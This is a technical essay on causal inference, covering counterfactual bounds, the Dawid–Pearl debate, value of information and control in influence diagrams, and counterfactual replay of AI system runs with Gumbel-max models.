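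One difference remains after the translation. In the usual theory of potential outcomes, a patient who was about to refuse the drug has the same outcome whether or not someone then forbids him to take it. Dawid requires only that the distribution of outcomes be the same in both cases. Richardson and Robins see no advantage in this weaker requirement, but they show that their own results do not need the stronger one.

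The table compares the four representations. An example of a cross-world question is whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

| Representation | Primitives | Interventions assumed | Cross-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical form | acts, states of the world, consequences | the available decisions, and one on each chance variable that is an argument of a mapping variable | yes |
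| Structural causal model | direct causes, disturbances, interventions | usually one on every variable | yes |
| Augmented graph | distributions under each regime | only on variables with a regime node | no |
| Single-world intervention graph | potential outcomes | only on the variables chosen as treatments | not within one graph |

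## Can data settle a counterfactual, and does a decision need one?

The doctor could answer her counterfactual question only because she had a probability for each way a patient can react to the drug. These probabilities were assumptions in the running example. No clinical trial, however large, could have supplied them, and her answer changes a good deal depending on which ones she picks.

### How far the answer can move

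If the patients react to advice as before, with 60% compliers, and p is the share of patients who are always cured, then the drug hurts a share of 0.4 − p. The original tables are consistent with any harmed share from 0 to 0.3, so p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.4.

The doctor's patient took the drug on her recommendation and recovered. If she had advised against it, his chance of recovery would have been

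0.75 × p/0.7 + 0.25.

| Always cured (p) | Helped | Hurt | Never cured | Recovers if advised against the drug | Recovers if kept from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The earlier answer of 0.57 is therefore one point in a range from 0.36 to 0.68.

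A perfect experiment on the treatment would not narrow this range. However many patients the doctor randomizes, she sees only one of each patient's two outcomes. She could observe the same patient twice, once with the drug and once without. But if he recovers the first time, he is no longer ill. If he falls ill again later, she has to assume that he reacts as he would have the first time.

The formula, unlike the range, assumes that a patient's reaction to advice is independent of his reaction to the drug. Balke and Pearl showed in the 1990s how to find such ranges in general. They treat the probability of every combination of t(r) and c(t) as an unknown and write each observed frequency as a sum of these unknowns. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then finds the smallest and largest answers that fit the observed frequencies.

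Here we can find the limits by hand, provided that there are no defiers and that advice affects recovery only through the drug. If the doctor advises 100 patients against the drug, 14 take it anyway and recover. These are always takers. If she recommends it to 100 similar patients, 56 take it and recover, so 42 of them must be compliers. When she advises against the drug, 32 patients recover without it. Eight of these are never takers, since 8 patients refuse the drug and recover when she recommends it. The other 24 are compliers.

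Of the 60 compliers, 42 recover with the drug and 24 without it. At least 42 + 24 − 60 = 6 of them must recover either way, and at most 24 can. Adding the 14 always-takers gives 20 to 38 of the 56 patients who match the evidence, which is again a proportion of 0.36 to 0.68. If there may also be defiers, the range widens to between 0.14 and 0.79.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three layers called seeing, doing and imagining, which match the questions about observation, action and counterfactuals in the doctor's example. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard, 2022) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that in almost all structural causal models, complete knowledge of the lower layers does not determine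 the layer above. For example, records of smokers and non-smokers do not determine what quitting would do, and trials of the drug do not determine p.

"Almost all" here means that if we picked a model's probabilities at random from a continuous range, we would have zero chance of picking an exception. One exception is a drug that cures everyone. Every patient who would recover without the drug would also recover with it, so p equals the recovery rate without the drug.

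The theorem concerns what follows from data without further assumptions. Inferring a counterfactual from a trial requires an added assumption about how each patient's outcome with the drug is related to their outcome without it.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The most common such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the drug hurts nobody. Jin Tian and Pearl studied it in *Probabilities of causation* (2000), along with the limits that hold without it. One of their quantities is the probability that a patient recovers with the drug but not without it, which is the share of patients the drug helps. The trial results limit this share to between 0.3, which is 0.7 − 0.4, and 0.6, the share who stay ill without the drug. Under monotonicity it is exactly 0.3, so p is 0.4 and the doctor's answer is 0.68, the upper end of her range.

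Data can refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. Suppose a genetic test divides the patients into two equal groups. All carriers recover with the drug, and 30% recover without it. Among non-carriers, 40% recover with the drug and 50% without it. The average recovery rates are still 0.7 with the drug and 0.4 without it, but the drug must hurt at least 10 in 100 non-carriers. If no such group turns up, the drug may still hurt some patients and help others who look the same in the data.

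The test also narrows the range. The share of always cured patients is exactly 0.3 among carriers and between 0 and 0.4 among non-carriers, so p lies between 0.15 and 0.35. For a patient who recovered with the drug, and whose own test result the doctor does not know, the chance of having recovered without it is between 0.21 and 0.5, instead of between 0.14 and 0.57. In general, if the recovery rates in a group are a with the drug and b without it, the range for the always cured share has width

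min(a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b).

The gap closes completely only if everyone or no one in the group recovers under one of the two treatments. Further tests can help a great deal, but they settle the counterfactual only if they make the outcome under at least one treatment certain.

Some counterfactuals need no bounds because the causal graph and the experimental results determine them. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) gives an algorithm that takes a graph and a query and either returns a formula for computing the answer from experimental results or shows that none exists. If none exists, there are two models with the same graph and experimental results but different answers. In the chain r → t → c, for example, a formula exists for the chance that a patient who took the drug would have recovered without it, but none exists if we also know that he recovered.

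### What a choice depends on

Dawid draws a radical conclusion from this. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, considers someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. She has one probability distribution, P₁, for how long the headache will last if she takes it, and another, P₀, for how long it will last if she does not. She assigns a loss L(y) to each duration y and chooses the action a with the smaller expected loss:

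expected loss of a = Σ Pₐ(y) × L(y).

Each sum contains only one of the two distributions, so however she measures her losses, her choice cannot depend on how the same headache would have gone under both actions. If she is unsure about P₁ and P₀ before she has data, she needs only her beliefs about each one separately, not how those beliefs are linked. To learn the distributions, she can look at two groups of people whose headaches she regards as similar to her own, one that took aspirin and one that did not.

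Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, shows what structural equations add to this problem. Let Y be the logarithm of the duration, and let

Y = μ₁ + E₁ with aspirin and Y = μ₀ + E₀ without it,

where the random terms E₁ and E₀ are normally distributed with variance σ² and correlation ρ. The effect of aspirin on one particular headache is then μ₁ − μ₀ + E₁ − E₀, which has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If ρ is 1, aspirin shifts every headache by the same amount. If ρ is 0, the effect varies, and aspirin makes some headaches last longer even if it shortens them on average. Both distributions, P₁ and P₀, are the same for every value of ρ, so data can never identify it. It is the counterpart of p in the doctor's problem.

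Heckerman and Shachter agree with Dawid on this point, since they consider the ordinary influence diagram adequate for making a decision. The value of p would affect the doctor's recommendation only if she also cared what would have happened otherwise, for instance if she thought hurting a patient was worse than failing to cure one.

The agreement ends with the definition of cause. Dawid distinguishes hypothetical questions from counterfactual ones, and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) he complains that even philosophers rarely do so. "Will my headache go if I take aspirin?" is hypothetical, because the speaker has not acted yet. "Would it have gone if I had not taken the aspirin?" is counterfactual, because she did take it. A decision maker needs to answer only hypothetical questions, which Dawid describes as a form of forecasting. Heckerman and Shachter's definition requires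 more than forecasting, because it compares two choices in the same state of the world.

They also wanted a foundation that would let people test causal claims empirically. A trial can show that the drug affects recovery, since a difference between the cure rates implies that recovery is responsive to the treatment. It cannot test a claim about how many patients the drug hurts. Canonical form therefore meets their standard for only some of the causal claims it can express.

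### Credit and blame

Judging what caused a past event is a different task from choosing an action. Dawid calls it finding the causes of effects, as opposed to the effects of causes, and notes that it arises in legal cases about responsibility. He accepts that such cases seem to need counterfactuals, but argued in 2014 that people had underestimated how hard they are to model.

The running example shows how hard they can be. Suppose a patient takes the drug, stays ill and sues the manufacturer. A civil court often has to decide whether it is more likely than not that the drug was to blame, which here means that he would have recovered without it. Of the 0.3 of patients who stay ill with the drug, a share of 0.4 − p would have recovered without it. The probability is therefore

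(0.4 − p)/0.3,

which runs from 0 when p is 0.4 to 1 when p is 0.1. A perfect trial gives the court no information at all about the question it has to answer. If the genetic test shows that the patient is a non-carrier, the range is 0.17 to 0.83. That is better, but it still leaves both verdicts open.

Dawid's argument assumes that the loss from a decision depends only on what actually happens. That assumption can fail when the decision is a verdict. A judge who wants to award damages only to patients whom the drug hurt has a loss that depends on what would have happened otherwise, so she needs a counterfactual to choose. Needing one does not mean she has the data to answer it. She can use bounds, defend an assumption such as monotonicity, or apply a legal rule that does not require an answer for the individual case. In the 2023 conversation, Dawid said that he had not been able to escape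 counterfactuals and that this annoyed him.

### Replies to Dawid

Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, grants that Dawid's approach is coherent and self-contained for questions about interventions. He objects to what it excludes: the probability that a treatment caused an outcome, the causes of effects, decisions tailored to one person, and much of the study of how an effect passes through intermediate variables. His deeper argument is about the source of causal knowledge, which he thinks people store as a picture of which variables "listen to" which others, a relation that a function can represent precisely. Someone who knows the functions can work out the counterfactuals as well as the effects of interventions.

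This defence works best where we know the mechanism from a source other than trial data. An engineer who designed a circuit knows what each gate does with every input, so she can say what the output would have been if an input had been different. The doctor has no such knowledge of her patient. She can write down the function c(t) in Pearl's framework, but she can't learn from the framework how many patients have each version of it.

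In a second article titled *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2022) replied that structural causal models are unnecessary for questions about observation and intervention, and that they suffer from "unresolvable ambiguities" when applied to counterfactuals. He questions the assumption that the random terms, and only those, stay the same in both courses of events. The patients who recovered only because of the doctor's encouragement illustrate his concern. Their c(t) changed with her advice while every cure rate stayed the same, so she could not have learned from any trial of the advice and the drug that c(t) was not fixed.

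Another disagreement is about determinism. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Pearl holds that we can meaningfully turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables, and Dawid denies this. The paper argues that Dawid is right even by Pearl's own standards. This matters for canonical form because a mapping variable assumes a definite fact about how each patient would respond to each treatment. Suppose instead that all patients are alike and that recovery is pure chance, with probability 0.7 with the drug and 0.4 without it. We then learn nothing about a patient from his recovery with the drug, and his chance of recovering without it would have been 0.4. That figure lies within the range of 0.14 to 0.57, but it reflects patients who have no fixed reaction rather than a mixture of four types.

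In another published comment, on Dawid's 2021 article, Shpitser (2022) questions the emphasis on decisions, pointing out that researchers carry out many studies to establish a scientifically interesting relationship rather than to help with a particular choice. A single study may influence a policy only as part of a large collection of evidence, or not at all. This describes much research fairly, but it does little to show that we need counterfactuals, because most such studies estimate an average effect, which depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each treatment.

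Dawid's objection also does not apply to everything written in counterfactual notation. Richardson and Robins could translate their graphs into Dawid's because each graph describes a single set of interventions. Only the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0), the outcomes with and without treatment, has no counterpart in his theory.

### When an inclination is evidence

The most serious challenge to Dawid's view of decisions is a bandit problem that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl described in 2015. An agent repeatedly chooses among several actions and learns from the rewards, but a hidden factor affects both the agent's natural choice and the reward.

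Suppose a doctor has to choose between drugs A and B. Something about the patient that she does not consciously notice, such as a slight pallor, influences both which drug she is inclined to give and how well each drug works. She leans towards each drug for half of her patients (the numbers in this example are invented).

| Her first inclination | Cured with A | Cured with B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
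| B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If a doctor choosing between two drugs always follows her inclination, her records show a cure rate of 0.2 for each drug. A randomized trial that ignores her inclination shows 0.4 for each. Neither source gives her a reason to prefer one drug over the other. But if she notes her inclination and then prescribes the other drug, her cure rate is 0.6.

Bareinboim and his co-authors regard this as counterfactual reasoning. The figure of 0.6 is the chance of recovery with B among patients who would otherwise have received A, which has the form of a third-layer question. Bareinboim and colleagues build on the idea in their 2026 introduction by defining counterfactual policies, which take the agent's intended action into account, and a way of randomizing that lets the agent learn the best such policy. They also study how to trade off the best result against the agent's autonomy.

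An ordinary influence diagram leads to the same advice once we add a node for the doctor's inclination, with an information arc to the decision. The doctor then has four policies: always give A, always give B, follow her inclination, or go against it. Their expected cure rates are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. Each entry in the table is an ordinary conditional probability of recovery, given an inclination and an imposed drug. She can estimate it by recording her inclination for each patient and then randomizing the drug, without needing to know how any one patient would have done with both drugs.

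Dawid's 2021 article already contains this node as t*, the treatment a patient would get if nobody intervened. Dawid treats t* as a feature of the patient that exists before the treatment.

The extra node is useful only if the doctor can read her inclination before she acts on it. Shpitser and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that one can learn the value a variable would naturally take and then set it to something else an instant later. If the doctor discovers her inclination only by acting on it, or if writing it down changes it, she cannot use it in any policy.

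With two drugs, she can even work out the missing figures without having recorded any inclinations in the trial. Half the patients in the group that received B would have received it anyway, and her own records show that 0.2 of such patients recover. Let x be the cure rate with B for the other half. The trial's overall rate gives

0.4 = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × x,

so x = 0.6. This requires the trial patients to resemble her own, and each patient to do as well on a drug that someone assigns as on the same drug when she chooses it. With three drugs, the method fails, because each drug still provides one equation but now has two unknown rates.

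Even when there is hidden confounding, knowing which treatment a physician is inclined to give does not always improve the decision. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to the rest. Let u be a patient's position in the age ranking, from 0 (youngest) to 1 (oldest). In one admissible setting of the model, a patient recovers with treatment 0 if u is below 0.4 and with treatment 1 if u is below 0.3. In the records, nobody recovers with treatment 0, while 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% recover with treatment 1. But if everybody got the same treatment, 40% would recover with treatment 0 and 30% with treatment 1. The worse treatment therefore looks better in the records, and a randomized trial is enough to correct the mistake. The physicians' inclinations add nothing, because the oldest fifth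 recover with neither treatment and the rest do better with treatment 0.

The bandit example therefore shows why an observable variable should not be left out of the diagram. The decision does not require a joint statement about incompatible actions. The counterfactual description is still useful in practice, because asking "What was I about to do?" may help the doctor realize that her own inclination belongs in the model.

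### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

The bandit also shows that people can sometimes sample directly from a distribution in the third layer. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) calls a distribution realizable if an experimenter can physically draw samples from it, and gives an algorithm that decides whether any given counterfactual distribution is realizable. The main constraint is that nobody can go back in time and put the same person through a different condition.

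Some distributions that seem to mix two courses of events pass this test. Suppose a drug works partly through its chemistry and partly because patients believe in it. We might ask how often patients would recover if they took the drug but believed what they would have believed without it. An experimenter could measure this by hiding the drug in the food of patients who had agreed to a trial that might include hidden doses. If 40% recover without the drug, 50% with a hidden dose and 70% with an open one, the chemistry adds 10 percentage points and the belief adds another 20.

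The experiment works because the drug affects the body and the patient's beliefs by separate routes, and the experimenter can control each one. Without a hidden dose, the experimenter would have to calculate the 50% from data on the drug, the belief and recovery. Shpitser and colleagues note that such calculations rely on the cross-world assumptions that come with independent random terms.

Park and Lee apply realizability to bandits. Their counterfactual actions send different versions of the same input to different mechanisms in one person, as the hidden dose does. They require the modeller to state which of these actions an experimenter can carry out, because a counterfactual can be precisely defined in mathematics and still be impossible to carry out. They give algorithms that discard actions that are equivalent to others or never better than them, while keeping at least one optimal action.

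A modeller can make the hidden dose an ordinary option in an influence diagram by splitting the treatment decision into two, one for what the patient swallows and one for what he is told. No such refinement lets the doctor determine p, because she would have to run the same patient's illness twice from the same starting point to sample the joint distribution of recovery with and without the drug.

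## What is it worth to know, set or control a variable?

The doctor cannot find out p, the share of patients who would recover with or without the drug. p does not affect her best choice, but it does affect how much she would gain from perfect knowledge of a patient before choosing. Decision analysts calculate the value of such knowledge by comparing two influence diagrams, and they calculate the value of being able to change a variable in the same way.

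### Paying to observe

The value of information about a variable X for a decision D is the gain from observing X just before choosing D:

(best expected utility with an arrow X → D) − (best expected utility without it).

In Shachter's holiday example, an arrow from the weather to the choice of activity means that the traveller knows the weather before she chooses, which is called perfect information or clairvoyance. If she measures utility in money, the difference in expected utility between the diagrams with and without the arrow is the most she should pay to learn the weather, and so the most she should pay for any forecast. Shachter adds that the traveller might get the same benefit from a resort with many activities, where she can choose each day once she knows the weather.

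The value of learning a variable before making a decision is never negative, because the decision maker can ignore what she learns. It is zero if she would make the same choice whatever she learned.

Shachter's 1999 conference paper, *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, points out that the difference technically only approximates the right price, because paying the fee leaves her poorer, which may change how much risk she will accept. Shachter and Heckerman avoid this problem by assuming that she maximizes either expected money or the expected value of an exponential utility function of money, since her choices then don't depend on how rich she is. The examples below use expected money.

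The definition fails for a variable that responds to the decision. In another of Shachter's examples, a patient who may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, must decide whether to take a drug with serious side effects. Knowing before she decides whether she has the disease would be very valuable, especially since the usual test removes some of her brain tissue. But the value of knowing beforehand whether she will recover is undefined in the diagram, because recovery depends on the treatment, so an arrow from recovery to the treatment decision would create a cycle.

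Canonical form solves this problem because a mapping variable is unresponsive to the decisions, so it can have an arrow to any of them. In Heckerman and Shachter's example of the smoker, the value of information about whether she will get cancer is undefined, but the value of information about how cancer depends on her decision is defined. It is the most she should pay for any test that gives information about the mapping variable, such as the test of her lung tissue.

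### What the doctor should pay

Suppose the patient accepts whatever the doctor chooses, so the treatment t is now the decision. A cure is worth 100 and the treatment costs 10. The mapping variable c(t) no longer requires an imaginary intervention, because the doctor can choose either value of t.

| c(t) | Probability | Value if treated | Value if not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| helped | 0.4 | 90 | 0 |
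| always cured | 0.3 | 90 | 100 |
| never cured | 0.2 | −10 | 0 |
| hurt | 0.1 | −10 | 100 |

If she knows nothing about the patient, treating him is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 and not treating him is worth 40, so she treats him. If she knew c(t), she would treat him only if the drug helps him. The expected value would then be

0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 76.

Knowing c(t) is therefore worth 16, and no test of the patient can be worth more.

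If the cure rates stay at 0.7 and 0.4, treating a patient whose c(t) is unknown is worth 60 and not treating him is worth 40, whatever p is. The expected value with knowledge of c(t) is 103 − 90p, so the knowledge is worth 43 − 90p. This is 34 at the lower limit, where p is 0.1, and 7 at the upper limit, where p is 0.4. When p is low, the drug hurts more patients, so the doctor gains more from identifying them.

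This is consistent with Dawid's argument that a decision doesn't depend on how a patient's two outcomes are related, because the doctor can't have clairvoyance. To work out what a real test is worth, she needs only the recovery rates with and without the drug for each test result, and a trial can supply those.

In the previous section's genetic test example, the recovery rates with and without the drug were 100% and 30% for carriers, and 40% and 50% for the equally numerous non-carriers. If she tests everyone, she treats only the carriers. The value is 90 for carriers and 50 for non-carriers, an average of 70, so the test is worth 10. Calculating this requires no further knowledge of p.

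The trial results for the two groups also restrict p to between 0.15 and 0.35, which puts the value of clairvoyance between 11.5 and 29.5. A doctor who had assumed that the drug hurts nobody would have set p at 0.4 and refused to pay more than 7 for any test, so she would have turned down this one at a price of 8. Without the trial results by group, the only safe limit is 34, the highest value that the overall cure rates allow.

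An imperfect test can be worth much less than a perfect one. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, rate the quality of an intervention from 0 to 1 and warn against basing recommendations on the value of a perfect one. Suppose, with p back at 0.3, that a test reads the patient's type correctly half the time and otherwise returns the type of a randomly chosen patient. It is worth 4.5, well under half of the perfect test's 16, because only the result "hurt" is strong enough evidence to change the doctor's choice. If the test reads the type correctly only 15% of the time, no result changes her choice, so the test is worthless.

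### Setting a variable and controlling it

Shachter and Heckerman distinguish two ways of changing an uncertain variable x. The value of do is the most one should pay for an atomic intervention that sets x to its best value, instead of leaving it alone. The value of control is the most one should pay a hypothetical wizard to set the mapping variable x(Y), which describes how x depends on its parents Y, to the best function.

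The value of do and the value of control can differ. Suppose the payoff is 1 if x matches a fair coin y and 0 otherwise, and x is normally heads or tails with equal probability, independently of y. The expected payoff is then 1/2. Setting x to either heads or tails leaves it at 1/2, so the value of do is zero. But a wizard could make x copy the coin, which would raise the expected payoff to 1, so the value of control is 1/2.

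Suppose a business sees a forecast of demand before it chooses how much stock to hold. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" doesn't bring in any customers, and Shachter and Heckerman, who use this example, put the value of do at zero. But fixing a useful forecast destroys information, so the diagram with the intervention has a lower expected value than the one without it. The value of do is then zero only if the business can decline the intervention.

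The business wants a more accurate forecast, which means changing how the forecast depends on demand. If the forecast has as many possible values as demand, the wizard can make it perfect, and controlling the forecast is then worth as much as clairvoyance about demand.

The wizard's best function can be hard to find because there may be many functions to compare. In the coin example, one can choose the best x separately for heads and for tails. This doesn't work for the forecast, because a report of "high" is informative only if the forecaster reports something else when demand is low.

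Both values assume an intervention without side effects. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the danger of this assumption with "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 horror story in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through his son's death. He values the wish using a diagram in which wealth is a decision that does not affect his family's safety. The correct diagram has arrows from the wish to both wealth and safety. The wish is therefore not a direct intervention on wealth, and the value of do for wealth does not measure the value of the wish.

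### Good news is different from control

Howard suggested a third measure, the value of revelation, partly because atomic interventions can be implausible. It measures how much the decision maker's prospects improve if she observes that x has its most desirable value. Because she observes x rather than setting it, she also learns about whatever normally influences x.

Shachter and Heckerman use income tax to show the difference between setting a variable and learning its value. Suppose a worker has a 0.9 chance of earning 100 and paying 30 in tax. Otherwise she loses her job and has no income or tax. Her expected income after tax is 63. If she could choose to pay no tax, it would rise to 90, so the value of do is 27. But if she learns that she will pay no tax, she must have lost her job, so her expected income falls to zero. The best thing she could learn is that she owes 30, which raises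 her expected income to 70, so the value of revelation is 7.

She can pay to find out the news but can't arrange for it to be good, so it would be odd to call this 7 a price. The value of clairvoyance averages over all the possible news. Here that average is zero because she has no decision that the news could improve, and a 0.9 chance of gaining 7 exactly offsets a 0.1 chance of losing 63.

According to Shachter and Heckerman's theorems, the values of do, control and revelation are equal if x has no parents, or if x d-separates its parents from the utility. The second condition holds for t in the original chain r → t → c. Once the doctor has recommended the drug, the patient's chance of recovery is 0.64. It rises to 0.7 if someone makes him take the drug, if a wizard makes him a patient who follows this advice, or if the doctor learns that he will take it. The condition fails in the coin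 and tax examples because the coin directly affects the payoff and income directly affects what the worker has left.

### What the graph alone can show

These calculations all require numbers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) worked out what can be learned from the graph alone when there is a single decision. They wanted to predict the behaviour of AI systems trained to maximize an objective. They say that a graph admits positive value of information for a variable if the value is positive for at least one set of probabilities and utilities that fits the graph.

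To check this for a variable X that is not a descendant of the decision D:

1. Add an arrow from X to D, if there isn't one already.
2. Check whether D and its other parents together d-separate X from every utility node that descends from D.

In an influence diagram with a single decision, an observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations available when it is made d-separate X from every utility node downstream of the decision. Knowing X then has no value in any model with that graph. If X is not d-separated in this way, it has positive value of information in at least one model with that graph.

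In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The school is therefore a requisite observation and gender is not. Observing race has no value if the model is given the school, but it could have value otherwise.

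One half of the proof is simple, because an optimal policy can ignore X if X carries no further information about the utility. The other half needs more than a statistical dependence, because an observation may change the expected outcome without changing the best choice. The proof therefore constructs a model in which X reveals a hidden coin flip, and the utility is 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The best policy has an expected utility of 1 with X and 1/2 without it.

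If the trail from X to the utility contains colliders, the construction uses X to decode what the decision maker already observes. Suppose the trail is X → W ← coin → utility, and the decision maker already observes W. Let X be a second coin, and let W record whether the two coins match. Neither X nor W alone helps to guess the hidden coin, but together they determine it, so X is again worth 1/2. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) reviews both parts of the proof.

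Removing the arrows from all nonrequisite observations to the decision gives what Everitt and colleagues call the minimal reduction of the graph. The graph admits positive value of control for X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node.

The traveller's forecast shows why the reduction is necessary. If she sees only the forecast, the path forecast → activity → satisfaction remains, and she may gain from a better forecast. If she also sees the weather, the forecast is nonrequisite, so the reduction removes the arrow from forecast to activity. This breaks the path, and a better forecast is worthless to her. Without the reduction, the path would remain and we would wrongly conclude that she might gain from a better forecast.

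The criterion for control doesn't depend on whether the decision maker can influence X. In a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks, the criterion applies even to the opinions users held before they saw any posts. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a separate control incentive for variables that the system's decision can affect.

A graph also does not show how large a value is, or even whether it is positive in a particular case. Suppose a gene raises a patient's chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.9 with a drug and from 0.2 to 0.6 without it. The gene is a requisite observation, but the drug adds 0.3 for everyone, so the doctor treats every patient and a test for the gene is worthless. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask how large the gain from information, measured as a ratio, could be across all possible nonnegative payoffs.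 They prove that deciding whether this ratio reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for perfect information in a decision tree, so no known algorithm is fast on all large trees.

With several decisions, removing one nonrequisite arrow can make another nonrequisite, so one repeats the check until no nonrequisite arrows are left. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved that in soluble diagrams the chance variables whose arrows remain are exactly those that can have positive value. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that one can find the best rule for each without knowing the rules for the decisions before it. Diagrams with no forgetting are soluble.

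Forgetting makes the problem harder because an earlier decision can then store information for a later one. Suppose an agent sees a coin at its first decision but not at its second, when it must guess how the coin landed. If it can see its first decision when it guesses, it can use that decision to record the coin and always guess correctly. Otherwise it is right only half the time. Lee and Bareinboim proposed a criterion for such diagrams in 2020. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its main requirements is necessary, but it is still unknown whether the whole criterion is complete.

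## What would have happened had an AI system acted otherwise?

The values of information and control concern choices not yet made, but after an accident people ask about a past choice. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that braked hard and had no accident, and ask whether the braking prevented one. With an AI system, the evidence often includes a step-by-step log of the whole run, so the question is how that same run would have gone with a different action.

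### Replaying a run

The usual model of such a run is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward for each action in each state. For every state and action, it also gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

To ask a counterfactual question, we rewrite each step as a structural equation:

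next state = f(state, action, U),

where U is a random draw. No action changes the draw, so it is an unresponsive variable, like the patient's reaction to the drug in the doctor's diagram. The recorded step tells us something about U, and we then apply f to the same U with another action. The alternative run is identical to the recorded one up to the first changed action. After that, it may pass through states that the system never visited.

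If a developer logged the program's random numbers, or the seed that generated them, she doesn't have to infer them and can rerun the program with one action changed. In a game or simulation, the environment is software too, so the replay also shows how the environment would have responded. The replay requires the same version of the program and the same arithmetic, since even a small rounding difference can change a later choice.

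People and the outside world can't be replayed. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice and the user acts on it. The developer can find out what the chatbot would have written with a different first sentence, but the log doesn't show how the user would have replied. If she reuses his recorded replies in the new run, she assumes that they don't depend on what the chatbot writes. She has to make an assumption about how chance affects his replies, just as she would about how it affects a patient's body.

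### One observation, two answers

This assumption can completely change the answer. Suppose an AI system can take one of two actions. The first leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second leads to them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The system took the first action, and outcome 2 occurred. What would have happened if it had taken the second?

One way to produce such outcomes is to draw a single number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and see which interval it falls into.

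| Outcome | Interval under the actual action | Interval under the other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Since outcome 2 occurred, the number was between 0.5 and 0.8. Under the other action, every number in that range gives outcome 3, so the outcome would certainly have been 3. But the order of the intervals is arbitrary. If we list outcome 2 first, its interval runs from 0 to 0.3 under both actions, and the outcome would certainly have stayed 2. Both versions give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from any data which is right.

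Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, pointed out this problem and proposed a different mechanism. It uses a separate random number for each outcome:

1. For each outcome j, draw uⱼ between 0 and 1 and compute gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
2. Choose the outcome with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is its probability.

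This procedure reproduces any set of probabilities. To compute the counterfactual, we keep the values of gⱼ that fit the observation and replace only the probabilities.

To work out the example, let eⱼ = −log uⱼ. Then log pⱼ + gⱼ equals log(pⱼ/eⱼ), so the outcome with the smallest eⱼ/pⱼ wins. We can think of eⱼ/pⱼ as the time at which an alarm rings for outcome j, with the first alarm deciding the result. Each eⱼ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which

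P(e₁ > a·e₂ and e₃ > b·e₂) = 1/(1 + a + b).

Under the actual action, outcome 2 wins if e₁ is more than 5/3 of e₂ and e₃ is more than 2/3 of e₂. The formula gives 1/(1 + 5/3 + 2/3) = 0.3, as it should. Under the other action, the two fractions change places. For outcome 2 to win under both actions, e₁ and e₃ must therefore both be more than 5/3 of e₂, which has probability 1/(1 + 5/3 + 5/3) = 3/13. Dividing by 0.3, the probability of what we observed, gives

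P(outcome stays 2) = (3/13)/0.3 = 10/13, or about 0.77.

Outcome 3 has the remaining probability of 0.23. Outcome 1 is impossible because the other action delays its alarm and doesn't change the alarm for outcome 2.

Oberst and Sontag call the general property counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, outcome j could have occurred instead only if the other action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of i. In the example, the factors are 0.4 for outcome 1, 1 for outcome 2 and 2.5 for outcome 3. Stability therefore rules out outcome 1 but allows both 2 and 3. The single-number method can violate stability. In one of Oberst and Sontag's examples, it changes the outcome from 2 to 3 even though the new action lowers the probability of 3 and doesn't change the probability of 2.

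Stability can be a strong claim. Oberst and Sontag prove that with two actions and two outcomes it implies monotonicity, the assumption that the doctor's drug hurts nobody. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives the highest probability the trial results allow that a patient who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it.

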